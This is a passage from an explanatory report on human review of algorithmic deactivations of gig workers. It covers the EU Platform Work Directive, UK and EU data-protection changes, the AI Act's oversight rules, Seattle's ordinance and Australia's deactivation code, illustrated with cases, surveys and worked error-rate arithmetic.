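Planted cases could also test a two-person rule like Uber's, whose value depends on how independently the two reviewers judge. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of flags against honest drivers. If the two work independently, both make this mistake in

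0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

of the cases. If the second simply copies the first, the figure remains 30%. For the 1,980 honest drivers in the example, that is the difference between about 178 wrongful deactivations and 594. In both situations the platform can truthfully say that two people approved every deactivation.

The EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work in sequence, where one confirms or challenges the other's decision, from reviewers who work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. Parallel review stops reviewers from copying each other, but it can't supply missing evidence. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 wrongly flagged cases, the file contains nothing that would clear the driver, so every reviewer confirms the flag. In the other 80, each reviewer independently makes a mistake one time in eight. One reviewer would then confirm 30% of the wrong flags. Two working in parallel would both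 confirm about 21%, compared with 9% (30% of 30%) if all their mistakes were independent. Adding a third or fourth reviewer would barely lower that 21%, but phoning the driver might, because the driver could provide the missing evidence.

An auditor can detect much of this by measuring how often the two reviewers disagree on planted cases of honest drivers. Independent reviewers with a 30% error rate should disagree on 42% of them. When the evidence is missing, they would disagree on about 18%, and if one copies the other, they would never disagree. Two excellent reviewers might also never disagree, but their answers to the planted cases would show that they were accurate.

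The rule makes the platform miss more fraud. If each reviewer also wrongly clears 10% of fraudsters, requiring two independent confirmations lets 19% of the flagged fraudsters keep their accounts. A manager who dislikes that result might encourage the second reviewer to agree with the first. Every file would still carry two names, but the platform would miss less fraud and most of the wrongful deactivations would return.

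## The EU Platform Work Directive and other new rules on human review

The Dutch regulator's criteria for a good reviewer are only guidance, but some of them also appear in EU legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Glovo. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law, a step called *transposition*, and only four met the deadline.

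### Who must make the decision

Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other equally harmful decision. The rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions under three exceptions, but Article 10(5) of the directive has none. It also leaves much less room to argue that a short suspension isn't serious enough to count. The directive's preamble defines restricting an account as any limitation on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. That covers a one-hour block, and presumably an account that stays open but no longer receives jobs.

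The automatic suspensions for which the Dutch authority fined Uber would therefore break the rule, however brief they were. So would an automatic 24-hour block for urgent safety risks, even though that might be a sensible compromise. If a stranger seems to be using a courier's account at 3 a.m., an employee has to compare the photographs before the platform suspends the account. A large platform can afford overnight staff for this. It is less clear whether the rule applies when the app rejects a blurred selfie and asks for another. The courier can't work in the meantime, but requiring an employee's decision for every bad photo would be odd.

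Article 10(2) requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and evaluate the effects. These people need the competence, training and authority to do the job, including authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing it. A reviewer would have a good claim if a manager punished them for clearing too many drivers, but a weaker one if everyone on the team had to get through 40 cases an hour.

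The Directive's requirements for competence and authority apply to the people in charge of "oversight and evaluation". Article 10(5) requires only that a human make the decision on an account. A platform could argue that it needs a small expert team to oversee the system but can let anyone decide on individual accounts.

According to *The Platform Work Directive* (Wray, 2026), a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the European Commission's expert group on the Directive described oversight as "human-on-the-loop". This means that people monitor the system and step in where necessary, without controlling every decision. The approach is workable for assigning millions of trips, but it would defeat the purpose of Article 10(5) if platforms applied it to suspensions.

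A court would probably not accept a token decision-maker. The preamble presents Article 10(5) as an addition to the GDPR's safeguards, and the official guidelines on the GDPR already reject fabricated human involvement. But the Directive would be clearer if it included the word "meaningful".

### A suspended courier, day by day

A hypothetical courier works in a country that has copied the Directive word for word. On Monday (day 0), software flags the courier's account because three customers reported missing food within a week.

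On **day 0**, an employee decides to suspend the courier's account. The platform must give the courier written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. This rule covers decisions that software supported as well as those it took, so the platform cannot avoid it by naming a human reviewer. In the 2023 Amsterdam appeal, the driver whom Uber had interviewed had no right to learn the logic behind the flag, because a human had made the decision. Under the Directive, that driver would at least receive written reasons.

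Article 9 also requires the platform to tell couriers, by their first working day, the grounds for suspension, the main parameters its systems use and the relative importance of those parameters.

On day 1, the courier asks for an explanation. The platform must provide a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons and has the competence, training and authority "necessary to exercise that function". Ken, the agent who told Pa Edrissa Manjang that Uber's decision stood, would not meet this requirement if, like the rest of the support staff, he couldn't see the face-check records. But the contact person's function is to explain the decision, so a well-informed agent with no power to restore the account might meet it.

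On **day 3**, the courier finds a photo showing one of the missing meals on the customer's doorstep and asks for a review. A union can make the request on the courier's behalf if national law allows it. The platform then has two weeks to send a written reply that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated".

**By day 14**, the platform must have corrected the suspension if it infringed the courier's rights. The Directive sets this deadline at two weeks after the adoption of the decision, which Wray also takes to mean the original decision.

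On **day 17**, the reply to the request for review is due, three days after the deadline for correcting the mistake. The two deadlines fall on the same day only if the courier asks for a review on the day of the suspension. Countries could fix this by requiring a faster reply, since the Directive lets them give workers more protection.

A courier who normally earns €80 a day from Monday to Friday has lost €1,120 by the end of day 17. Article 11 doesn't lift the suspension during the review. If the platform can't correct an infringement, it must offer adequate compensation, and the courier can argue that unlocking the account doesn't restore the lost income.

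The duty to correct has a more serious limitation, because it applies only when a decision infringes the worker's rights. The preamble gives labour rights, non-discrimination and data protection as examples. An honest mistake about whether a meal arrived doesn't obviously infringe any of these. The courier could argue that the platform relied on inaccurate personal data, or that the contract doesn't permit suspension without a good reason, but either argument turns a simple question about a photo into a legal dispute.

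### Workers who may fall outside these rights

*Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) points out that Article 11 does not apply to people who are also "business users" under the EU's 2019 regulation on online marketplaces. They have to use the complaint procedures in that regulation instead. This exception probably matters more for freelancers who find clients on a website than for Uber drivers. The regulation covers online intermediaries, and in 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union classified Uber's service as transport.

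The exclusion concerns only Article 11, so a human would still have to make any decision to suspend a business user. However, the preamble says the 2019 regulation should prevail on "human review of significant decisions", which platforms could cite to argue for a broader exclusion.

Wray reports that, in the Commission's view, the Directive doesn't cover people who work without a registered account, such as those who rent someone else's. The preamble also encourages platforms to verify identities reliably. The Directive bans searching for a face among many stored ones, but platforms may still compare a selfie with the worker's own stored photo. The sort of check that Manjang had to take is therefore still allowed if it complies with the GDPR.

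Under Article 3, couriers who work for a subcontractor should have the same protection as those who contract directly with the platform. This is difficult to provide because the platform runs the software but the courier's contract is with another company. Wray gives the example of human review, which the platform would have to carry out for someone with whom it has no contract.

These rights are also hard to use when there is no visible decision. Wang gives the example of freelancers who stay on a platform for months while their invitations dwindle. The cause might be the ranking algorithm, falling demand or a change to their profile. The preamble gives workers a right to an explanation even for "the lack of a decision", but they first have to suspect that something has happened. Wang suggests that platforms keep records linking changes in ranking to dates and to the work available at the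 time.

### Catching a reviewer who approves everything

A platform could satisfy much of the Directive on paper even if the employee who suspended the courier kept confirming every flag within ten seconds.

| Requirement | Compliance on paper | What could expose the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides (Article 10(5)) | An employee clicks "confirm" | A court that insists on a real decision |
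| Enough competent staff with authority to override (10(2)) | Training certificates and a manual that permits overrides | More cases than the staff have time to read |
| Evaluation at least every two years (10(1)) | A report that counts decisions and appeals | A fresh investigation of a random sample |
| Written reasons (11(1)) | Software fills in the rule and the trip numbers | Reasons that contradict evidence in the file |
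| Review on request (11(2)) | The same employee defends the original decision | A reply that ignores the courier's new evidence |

The evaluation could be the most powerful of these. According to Wray, the expert group suggested using representative samples because nobody can evaluate every decision. If investigators contacted 200 suspended couriers and found that 60 had done nothing wrong, that would show that a reviewer who had never cleared anyone had missed wrongful suspensions. But the Directive doesn't prescribe a method, so a platform could instead check only that each of the 200 files contains an approval and report perfect compliance.

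Workers' representatives must take part in the evaluation, so they could insist on a proper investigation, but only on platforms that have such representatives. Article 15 does not extend this right to representatives of self-employed workers, so a platform without employees might carry out the evaluation without anyone representing the workers. The ETUC also wants representatives to have an expert's help with all their rights concerning algorithms. The Directive guarantees this help only for formal consultation about new or changed systems, and the platform has to pay for it only if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

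The right to a review in Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive is weaker than the article's heading, "Human review", suggests. The text doesn't require a different person to conduct the review, or state expressly that a person must do it at all. A detailed reply used to be decent evidence that someone had read the file, but a language model can now write a precise and well-substantiated defence of almost any flag. An auditor would do better to check whether the reply addresses the worker's evidence, such as a photo of the delivery on the doorstep.

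Article 21 may be more useful to a courier who goes to court, because it lets judges order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. That evidence could include a log of how long the reviewer spent on the case and which records they opened. With such a log, the Amsterdam drivers could have disputed Uber's description of its risk team in 2021.

Data protection authorities will enforce the data protection aspects of Articles 7 to 11 and can impose fines up to the same ceiling that applied to Uber's fine in 2026. An authority could therefore fine a platform for suspending workers without a human decision, even if one of the exceptions in Article 22 would have applied.

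### After the deadline

The four countries that met the deadline were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026), who cites a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the Directive.

The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania, and said that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, had urged the government to present a draft before the deadline and suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in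 *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracting in the sector.

The Netherlands, Uber's European base, isn't among the four either. Until it adopts a law implementing the Directive, a driver in Amsterdam can't sue Uber for breaching Article 10(5), because a directive doesn't impose duties directly on private companies. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, which could help a driver who argues that a token reviewer isn't enough under the GDPR. People can sometimes also sue their government for losses caused by its delay in implementing a directive.

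The Commission can open infringement proceedings against the other countries. It starts with a formal letter, and if a country still doesn't act, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice and ask for fines. Agence Europe's *European Commission criticises numerous EU countries for failing to transpose legislation* (2025) reported that the Commission opened such proceedings on 24 July 2025 over a renewable energy directive that countries should have transposed by 21 May. At the same pace, the first letters about platform work would go out in early February 2027.

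On deadline day the Commission only urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Fines can take years. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million over a whistleblower directive that was due in December 2021. Simet and Bacciarelli also mention a fine for Spain of €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day over parental leave and other family rights. The daily fine adds up to about €7.2 million a year, which is unlikely to put much pressure on a government.

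Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for Human Rights Watch, want the Commission to start proceedings promptly. They cite the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own accounts, and they probably couldn't tell whether a person had also been involved. Still, it suggests that the initial checks were poor and that somebody later corrected many of the mistakes.

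Unions mostly support the Directive but worry about how governments will implement it. ETF, the European federation of transport workers' unions, says it will end "robofiring". The Directive will end deactivations with no human involved if countries enforce it, but it may not end nominal review. The ETUC accuses platforms of lobbying governments to dilute or delay the rules. *Delivery workers demand stronger protections* (Simits, 2026) reports that 14 delivery workers' unions in Greece asked in October for stronger protections in the national law.

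Unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The Directive bars governments from using it as grounds for reducing protection, but a government could give another reason.

Platforms have mainly objected to the Directive's presumption that workers are employees when a platform controls their work. In *Europe has the opportunity to make Platform Work work for everyone*, the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway.com argues that employment can be rigid and limit what couriers earn, but concedes that independent contracting has "too often left couriers without adequate social protections". Employment status also matters for human review, because employees have dismissal rights beyond those in the Directive and representatives who can take part in the evaluations.

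### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain took a different approach in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law with new rules that have applied since February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

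So British law includes the word "meaningful", which is missing from Article 10(5), and a platform can't comply merely by showing that an employee clicked a button. But the Act hardly defines the word, and doesn't mention time, evidence or the power to disagree. Ministers can specify in regulations which situations count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could make the test stricter or accept a quick look at the screen. The data protection regulator's draft guidance is fairly strict, and under it spot checks are insufficient.

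The Act is much more permissive about fully automated decisions. British companies can now use software alone to make most significant decisions, without relying on contract, consent or a specific law. They must tell the person about the decision, let the person respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone. A platform that closes accounts over failed face checks would therefore have to meet stricter conditions than one that closes them over low ratings.

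The government argued that the old rules were unclear and discouraged useful automation. This argument has some merit, because a company that may openly say software made a decision has less reason to hire nominal reviewers and can spend the money on good appeals. Openly automated decisions followed by a fast, independent review might well serve drivers better than nominal review in advance.

But a driver then loses income before anyone looks at the case. Platforms also still have an incentive to name a reviewer, because the safeguards apply only when there was no meaningful human involvement. This makes the vague definition more of a problem, since the driver's right to an appeal may depend on it.

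### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The current article is worded as a right with three exceptions. The proposal would reword it to allow companies to make solely automated decisions if one of the same three conditions applies.

The change to the contract condition matters most for platforms. Under it, automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. A driver could then no longer rebut Uber's claim that automation was necessary by pointing to the company's promises of human review.

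The Commission presents this as a clarification, and the current test is awkward. A human could make almost any decision if the company hired enough people, so under a strict reading the exception would rarely apply. An online shop that decides instantly whether a customer can pay by invoice shouldn't have to prove that no employee could have made that decision.

Deactivation is different because the stakes are higher and there are often few cases. By Uber's count, its European deactivations over low ratings in 2021 were few enough for one employee to review. Wording that helps the online shop would also help a platform that prefers not to pay that employee. The platform would still have to show that the automated decision was in some sense necessary for the contract, and to offer human intervention afterwards, but it would no longer have the main reason to involve a person beforehand.

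If the proposed rewrite of Article 22 of the GDPR became law, the Platform Work Directive would limit the harm, because Article 10(5) of the directive requires a human decision whatever Article 22 allows. But in countries that had not yet transposed the directive, workers could lose part of their GDPR protection before they gained the new rights.

The proposal still seems to be under negotiation. In July 2026, the EU adopted changes to its AI Act that people also call the Digital Omnibus, but these came from a separate proposal and did not alter Article 22.

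### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for decisions about ending work relationships, for allocating tasks based on personal behaviour or traits, or for monitoring and evaluating workers. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article specifically mentions.

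Article 26 separately requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A platform that builds its own fraud software would have to meet both sets of duties.

These rules would improve the reviewer's screen more than the Platform Work Directive would. A developer whose software shows only "high risk", with no reasons and no way to reject the result, would struggle to comply with Article 14. A platform that buys its face-check software from another company would also have grounds to demand information about error rates.

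The AI Act is less useful against a reviewer who approves everything. A system can comply with Article 14 by letting people override it, even if they never do. The experiments on automation bias also give little reason to think a warning would change much when reviewers lack time or evidence. Article 26 is more relevant because it covers authority and support, but it sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require anyone to test whether reviewers notice mistakes.

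The Act may also not cover some deactivation software, because it applies only to systems that infer outputs from data and excludes simple rules written entirely by people. Uber's "McFly" rule, which only counted suspicious logins and failed identity checks, might not be covered. A trained model that scores drivers for fraud almost certainly would be, although deactivation affects the worker the same way in either case.

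None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026). The argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. Until the duties apply, reviewers may work for another 16 months with screens that show them almost nothing. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that private companies already use when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Platforms update their fraud models often, so they and the regulators will probably disagree about which updates are significant.

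## Deactivations reviewed by outside bodies in Seattle and Australia

The EU's Platform Work Directive entitles workers to a review by the platform that deactivated them. Some workers in Seattle can also take their case to a court, and some in Australia can take theirs to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. An outside body that can demand evidence is much more likely to find out whether a platform's reviewer exercised any judgment, but it can only hear cases from workers who qualify and only consider questions the law allows.

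### Notice, records and review in Seattle

Seattle passed its App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance in August 2023, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. The law applies to companies with more than 250 gig workers, according to Courthouse News' *Uber, Instacart challenge Seattle gig worker law at Ninth Circuit* (2025). It covers delivery apps such as Uber Eats and Instacart but not ride-hailing, as The Race to the Bottom's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Seattle’s App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* explains.

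A company that wants to close a courier's account must normally give 14 days' written notice and name the rule the courier broke. It must also give the courier access to the records behind the decision and have a human review the deactivation. Since the notice comes first, the courier should usually be able to keep earning while disputing the accusation. The company can deactivate a courier immediately only for "egregious misconduct" or when another law requires it.

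Seattle's other standards are harder to meet with an employee who confirms every flag. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?*, the company must investigate fairly and objectively, apply its rules consistently, keep penalties proportionate, and show that a violation more likely than not occurred. That last standard bars a platform from deactivating a worker as a precaution because of, say, a 9% chance that the worker is a fraudster.

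The ordinance also bans some reasons for deactivation. Uber tells its Seattle couriers that it can't deactivate them for rejecting offers, for contacting the company, or solely because of a number calculated from customers' ratings. Low average ratings were one of the grounds for the deactivations that led to the 2026 Dutch fine. In Seattle, deactivating a courier solely for a low average rating would be unlawful even if an employee had carefully reviewed the decision.

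A Seattle courier who thinks a deactivation is unwarranted must first challenge it through the company's internal procedure, within 90 days, and can then sue. Until 31 May 2027, the city may investigate whether a company gave notice, provided records and followed the required steps, but not whether it had a permissible reason, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. A company whose reviewer approves every deactivation in ten seconds could therefore pass an investigation if its paperwork was in order. From June 2027, the city can also enforce the company's duties to investigate fairly and to prove the violation. Until then, couriers who lose their accounts over baseless complaints must contest the reason without the city's help, and few will sue over a delivery account.

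Seattle analyses records that companies submit and publishes its findings, according to *App-Based Worker Ordinances*, from the city's Office of Labor Standards. The city doesn't appear to have published how many couriers have challenged a deactivation, settled or got their accounts back.

### The lawsuit by Uber and Instacart

Uber and Instacart asked a federal court to block the ordinance, arguing that it was too vague and that it violated their right to free speech by regulating what their written deactivation policies contain. At the appeal hearing in July 2025, Uber's lawyer David Zionts said the city couldn't explain why its economic goals required a "standalone regulation of the contents of a written policy". The city's lawyer said deactivations before the ordinance had "no human beings in the process".

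On 4 March 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld the district judge's refusal to grant the companies a preliminary injunction in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026). The majority held that the ordinance regulates conduct and not speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Instacart Lose Appeal to Block Seattle Gig Worker Law* (2026). The majority added that even if the ordinance did regulate speech, it would be commercial speech, which governments can regulate more easily.

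The ruling keeps the ordinance in force but doesn't finally decide whether it is constitutional, because the appeal concerned only whether to block it temporarily. In August 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported the companies, listed the March opinion as the latest step in the case.

### What happened to Seattle's ride-hail drivers

Seattle had an earlier scheme for Uber and Lyft drivers. From July 2021 to January 2023, the Drivers Union, a Teamsters affiliate, ran a centre that helped them challenge deactivations, with arbitration available if the two sides couldn't agree. Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023), in *Deactivation with and without Representation*, analysed about 1,400 of the centre's cases, surveyed 134 drivers and held focus groups with 16.

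About 80% of the drivers the union helped got their accounts back, according to Yoon-Hendricks (2023), in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*. Their median suspension lasted 111 days. A driver who would otherwise have earned $150 a day, five days a week, would have lost nearly $12,000 in that time.

One of them, Anwar Abdella, had driven for Uber for almost ten years when, he said, two drunk passengers attacked him. He left them at the roadside, and they called the police, who soon found that he was not at fault. Uber had already deactivated him, and he said he got no response until the centre helped him months later. He got his account back after about eleven months. A reviewer who had phoned Abdella or the police could probably have settled the matter within days. Uber told the newspaper that its evaluation process was "rigorous" and "controlled by humans".

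An outside advocate also needs evidence that doesn't come from the platform. The Drivers Union's staff used to spend two to three hours on each report of a driver's lost wages, and the software described in *FareShare* cut this to about two minutes. The software also let the union's lawyers check the platform's information against the driver's own records before arbitration.

A statewide scheme has since replaced the city's. Uber drivers who lose access for three or more days can appeal. They and Uber have 30 days to find an informal solution, after which Uber must show just cause and a third party can resolve the dispute. However, the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* lists deactivations that drivers can't appeal, including those for fraud, assault and harassment. All four drivers in the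 2023 Amsterdam appeal were accused of fraud. If Uber's accusation is enough to rule out an appeal, a driver whom software wrongly flags for fraud has less protection than one with an expired licence.

### Who can use the Australian system

The Fair Work Commission can hear unfair deactivation claims from "employee-like" workers. This legal category covers platform contractors who, for example, have little control over how, when or where they work, according to the law firm HR Legal (2025).

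They must also have worked regularly through the platform for at least six months. The Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024), in force since 25 February 2025, counts work as regular if it averages 60 paid hours a month or takes place on three days a week. Waiting between jobs doesn't count as paid time, so a courier who is logged in for 90 hours a month but paid for 55 would fail the first test. The same courier could pass the second by delivering every Friday, Saturday and Sunday.

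The Commission applies the six-month rule strictly. One driver started with Uber on 8 November 2025 and lost the account on 3 May 2026, five days short of six months. The Commission dismissed the claim without considering whether the deactivation was fair, according to the summary *Application by the Applicant* (2026) on Fair Work Mate, a site that covers the Commission's decisions. A platform could therefore approve every deactivation of a new worker without real review, and the Commission could not intervene.

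### How much human contact the Code requires

For ordinary complaints about a worker's conduct or performance, the Code sets out these steps:

1. The platform warns the worker in writing and gives a reason. It can skip this step if it has reasonable grounds, for instance in cases of fraud or urgent safety risks.
2. If the problem continues, the platform sends a preliminary notice explaining why it is considering deactivation.
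3. The worker can reply and ask to discuss the notice with a representative of the platform. A union delegate may take part, but a lawyer acting professionally may not.
4. A "human representative" of the platform must consider the reply and any discussion. The platform must then make whatever further inquiries are reasonably warranted.
5. The platform may close the account only for a valid reason that it considers, on reasonable grounds, to be established.

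The fourth step is unusually specific in requiring a person to consider what the worker said. An employee who only clicks "confirm" on a flag has not done this. But the platform can suspend the account before it sends the notice, so the worker may lose income throughout the process.

The human also has a smaller role than it first appears. The Code requires a person to consider the worker's response "if any". Suppose a customer accuses a courier of theft while the courier is in hospital and can't reply. Under a separate clause, an unanswered complaint counts as established if it would justify deactivation if true. It seems software could flag the courier, suspend the account, send the notice and close the account when the time to respond runs out, without breaking the Code. The same clause applies if the courier's answer doesn't "provide adequate information to address the report or complaint",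 and adequate information is hard to provide if the platform has described the complaint vaguely.

The Code also does not require the person who reads the reply to make the decision, or to have any particular training or authority. The platform only has to keep the records it considers reasonably necessary to show compliance. A platform that has to defend itself before the Commission has good reason to keep more, but this discretion would be a serious weakness if nobody ever checked.

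None of these steps apply to serious misconduct, and the Fair Work Commission can't find a deactivation for it unfair. This might tempt a platform to describe an ordinary dispute as serious misconduct. When Uber deactivated a driver, Al Hussein, over "sexually inappropriate behaviour", which he denied, it argued before the Commission that the Code did not apply at all.

The Fair Work Commission can still examine whether the alleged misconduct happened, as it did in *Shahid Mansoor v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), a case against Uber, and *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025). In both cases, it ordered the company to reactivate the worker and pay lost earnings. A platform that skips the Code and then fails to establish serious misconduct has also given up its best alternative defence.

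### What the Commission has decided

Rahul Kumar's case is the closest to a deactivation based on an automated flag. Uber deactivated him as an Uber Eats courier because of a low customer satisfaction rating. After hearing evidence from Kumar and an Uber representative in July 2025, the Commission was not satisfied that Uber had followed the Code, according to Fair Work Mate's *[2025] FWC 2275* (2025). Unlike the Seattle ordinance, the Code says poor ratings can be a valid reason for deactivation if the platform's standard is reasonable and the worker knew about it.

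Zeeshan Aslam Khan had delivered for Uber Eats since November 2022. The company closed his account on 29 July 2025 because of customers' complaints, and he applied to the Fair Work Commission three days later. Uber argued that it had followed the Code, but its staff had given Khan too little information about the complaints, according to Fair Work Mate (2026). A courier who learns only that "a customer reported unsafe behaviour" can't point out, for example, that the app shows a different courier at that address. The Commission ordered Uber to reactivate Khan's account and pay him what he had lost, and left the two sides to work out the amount.

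Uber has also won cases. It sent one courier a preliminary notice on 22 October 2025 after three complaints about their driving, and closed the account a week later. The courier said the complaints were biased. Uber's industrial relations lead, Laura Tierney, gave evidence about how the company handles complaints, and the Commission found that Uber had complied with the Code, according to Fair Work Mate. The Commission also dismissed a claim by a driver whom two passengers had accused of asking for payment outside the app, Fair Work Mate reports.

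A platform can follow all the steps and still deactivate an innocent worker, because the Code requires reasonable grounds, not proof. The time a platform takes also shows little about how carefully it considered a worker's reply. In a case that reached a larger panel of the Fair Work Commission, a driver answered Uber's preliminary notice on the same day, 29 March 2025, and Uber sent its final notice ten days later. Someone may have investigated for those ten days, or the reply may have sat in a queue for nine days and been read in a minute. A hearing is useful because the Commission can ask the platform what it did.

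The Commission doesn't seem to have published totals for applications, settlements or reinstatements, but its file numbers give a rough idea of how many applications it received. The same driver applied on 9 April and again on 24 April, and the files were numbered 38 and 53. If the Commission numbers these files consecutively, it was receiving about one a day. Mansoor's file was number 141, so there were probably at least that many applications in 2025.

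Some cases end without a ruling on fairness. When Tanzeel Ur Rehman challenged his deactivation, Uber Eats chose not to defend it and reactivated him on 20 February 2026, before the hearing. He still wanted his lost pay, but the Fair Work Commission explained that it can restore pay only if it also orders reactivation. A platform that restores an account early helps the worker, but it may also try to avoid covering the lost pay by arguing that the Commission no longer has a reactivation to order.

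When the Commission orders reactivation, the Code requires the platform to restore the worker's previous access and a status or ranking at least as high as before. This prevents the platform from reopening the account but sending the worker fewer jobs because of a lost ranking.

### Safety, fraud and the cost of a hearing

Platforms have a serious argument that some of these protections put passengers at risk. Suppose 100 drivers have each been accused of harassing a passenger, and the evidence makes each accusation 40% likely to be true. Requiring proof on the balance of probabilities would keep all 100 on the road, including about 40 who did it, while removing them all would deprive about 60 innocent people of their income. It isn't obvious which is worse, and it depends on how serious the harassment was.

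Seattle's ordinance avoids the hardest version of this problem because it covers couriers, who are rarely alone in a car with a customer. Australia's Code deals with it by allowing Uber to suspend drivers immediately. That seems right for accusations of violence, provided the platform investigates quickly.

Safety also limits what a platform can tell the driver. Uber told Work-Bites (*NYC App-Based Drivers*) that it tries to give drivers enough information to respond without "so much detail that the rider may be identified". A driver who had only one passenger on Tuesday night would know who complained if Uber mentioned the night. The Australian Code lets platforms withhold information about a person if they reasonably think disclosure would put that person at risk. An outside body could help, since a tribunal can in principle look at details that the driver can't see.

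Washington State excludes fraud cases from appeals altogether. Uber's argument that explaining deactivations helps fraudsters doesn't justify this, because an arbitrator could examine the evidence in confidence.

Hearings are also expensive compared with the revenue many couriers bring in for a platform. A company may prefer reactivating someone it still suspects to sending a manager to a hearing, so a concession doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong. Lyft told The Seattle Times that unnecessary deactivations hurt its business. This is true when the company loses a good driver who is hard to replace, but much less so in a city with a long waiting list of new drivers.

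### What workers report about a second look

Most deactivated workers never reach a court or tribunal, so surveys are the main evidence about what happens to them. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) reports a survey of 127 workers in Texas, only 40 of whom had been deactivated. Platforms later cleared "nearly half" of those 40, or fewer than 20 people. Human Rights Watch, which also cites the survey in its criticism of EU delays, concluded that the error rate was high.

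The sample was small and not random. Human Rights Watch worked with Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, which hired one platform worker in each of three cities to recruit others. They shared the survey on social media and handed out flyers where workers wait for orders or passengers. Of the 1,028 people who opened the survey, 476 answered at least one question. The researchers removed ineligible, unreliable and fraudulent responses, which left 127. Participants received a $15 gift card.

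Even with a random sample, a result based on 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Workers with a grievance may also have been more likely to take part. Human Rights Watch says the results can't be generalised.

The clearances are still informative because in each case the platform apparently blocked a worker and then decided that the worker had done nothing wrong. Some of these blocks may have been short precautionary suspensions that ended as soon as a competent reviewer looked at the file. If so, the review worked, and the problem was that it came after the block.

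*Fired by An App* (2023), by Rideshare Drivers United and the civil rights group Asian Law Caucus, reports on a larger survey of 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California. Two-thirds had been deactivated, temporarily or permanently. Of those, 30% said they received no explanation, and 42% said the company blamed customer complaints. The Asian Law Caucus' *Unchecked Discrimination and Secret Algorithms Fuel Deactivation Crisis Among CA Rideshare Drivers* (2023) adds that 40% of deactivated Uber drivers and 16% of deactivated Lyft drivers said they didn't receive enough information on how to appeal.

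Both organisations campaign for drivers, and the sample looks unusual. Driving was the main source of income for 81% of respondents, whereas a national survey cited in the same report found that app-based work was the main job for 31% of app-based workers. People who drive full time meet more passengers and have more chances to be deactivated, so two-thirds is probably too high for Californian drivers in general. The difference between Uber and Lyft is harder to attribute to the sample, since both groups of drivers answered the same survey.

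### What a reversal rate can and can't show

Two New York organisations report very different outcomes for drivers who appeal deactivation. The legal organisation AALDEF surveyed 341 deactivated drivers. Of the 154 Uber drivers who had tried to appeal, 95% were still locked out, according to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*. The Independent Drivers Guild, which represents drivers in appeals, replied that it had won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened. It suggested that the survey's organisers had been victims of fraud. Uber said it couldn't confirm the 4,000 figure.

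Both figures could be roughly right. Suppose 1,000 drivers appeal and 900 get their accounts back. Most of the 900 return to work and no longer think of themselves as deactivated. A survey of deactivated drivers might then reach all 100 whose appeals failed but only five whose appeals succeeded, which would give a failure rate of 95%. The guild may also open mostly cases it expects to win, such as those where a driver only has to upload a new document.

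In Seattle, more than half of the deactivations that reached the resolution centre were for "minor" issues, such as an expired licence or a scanned document instead of the original. Many reversals of these deactivations don't show that the platform made a mistake. If a licence expired in March and the driver renewed it in April, the platform was right both to block the account and to restore it. A false result in an automated background check is different, because the driver never had a problem to fix.

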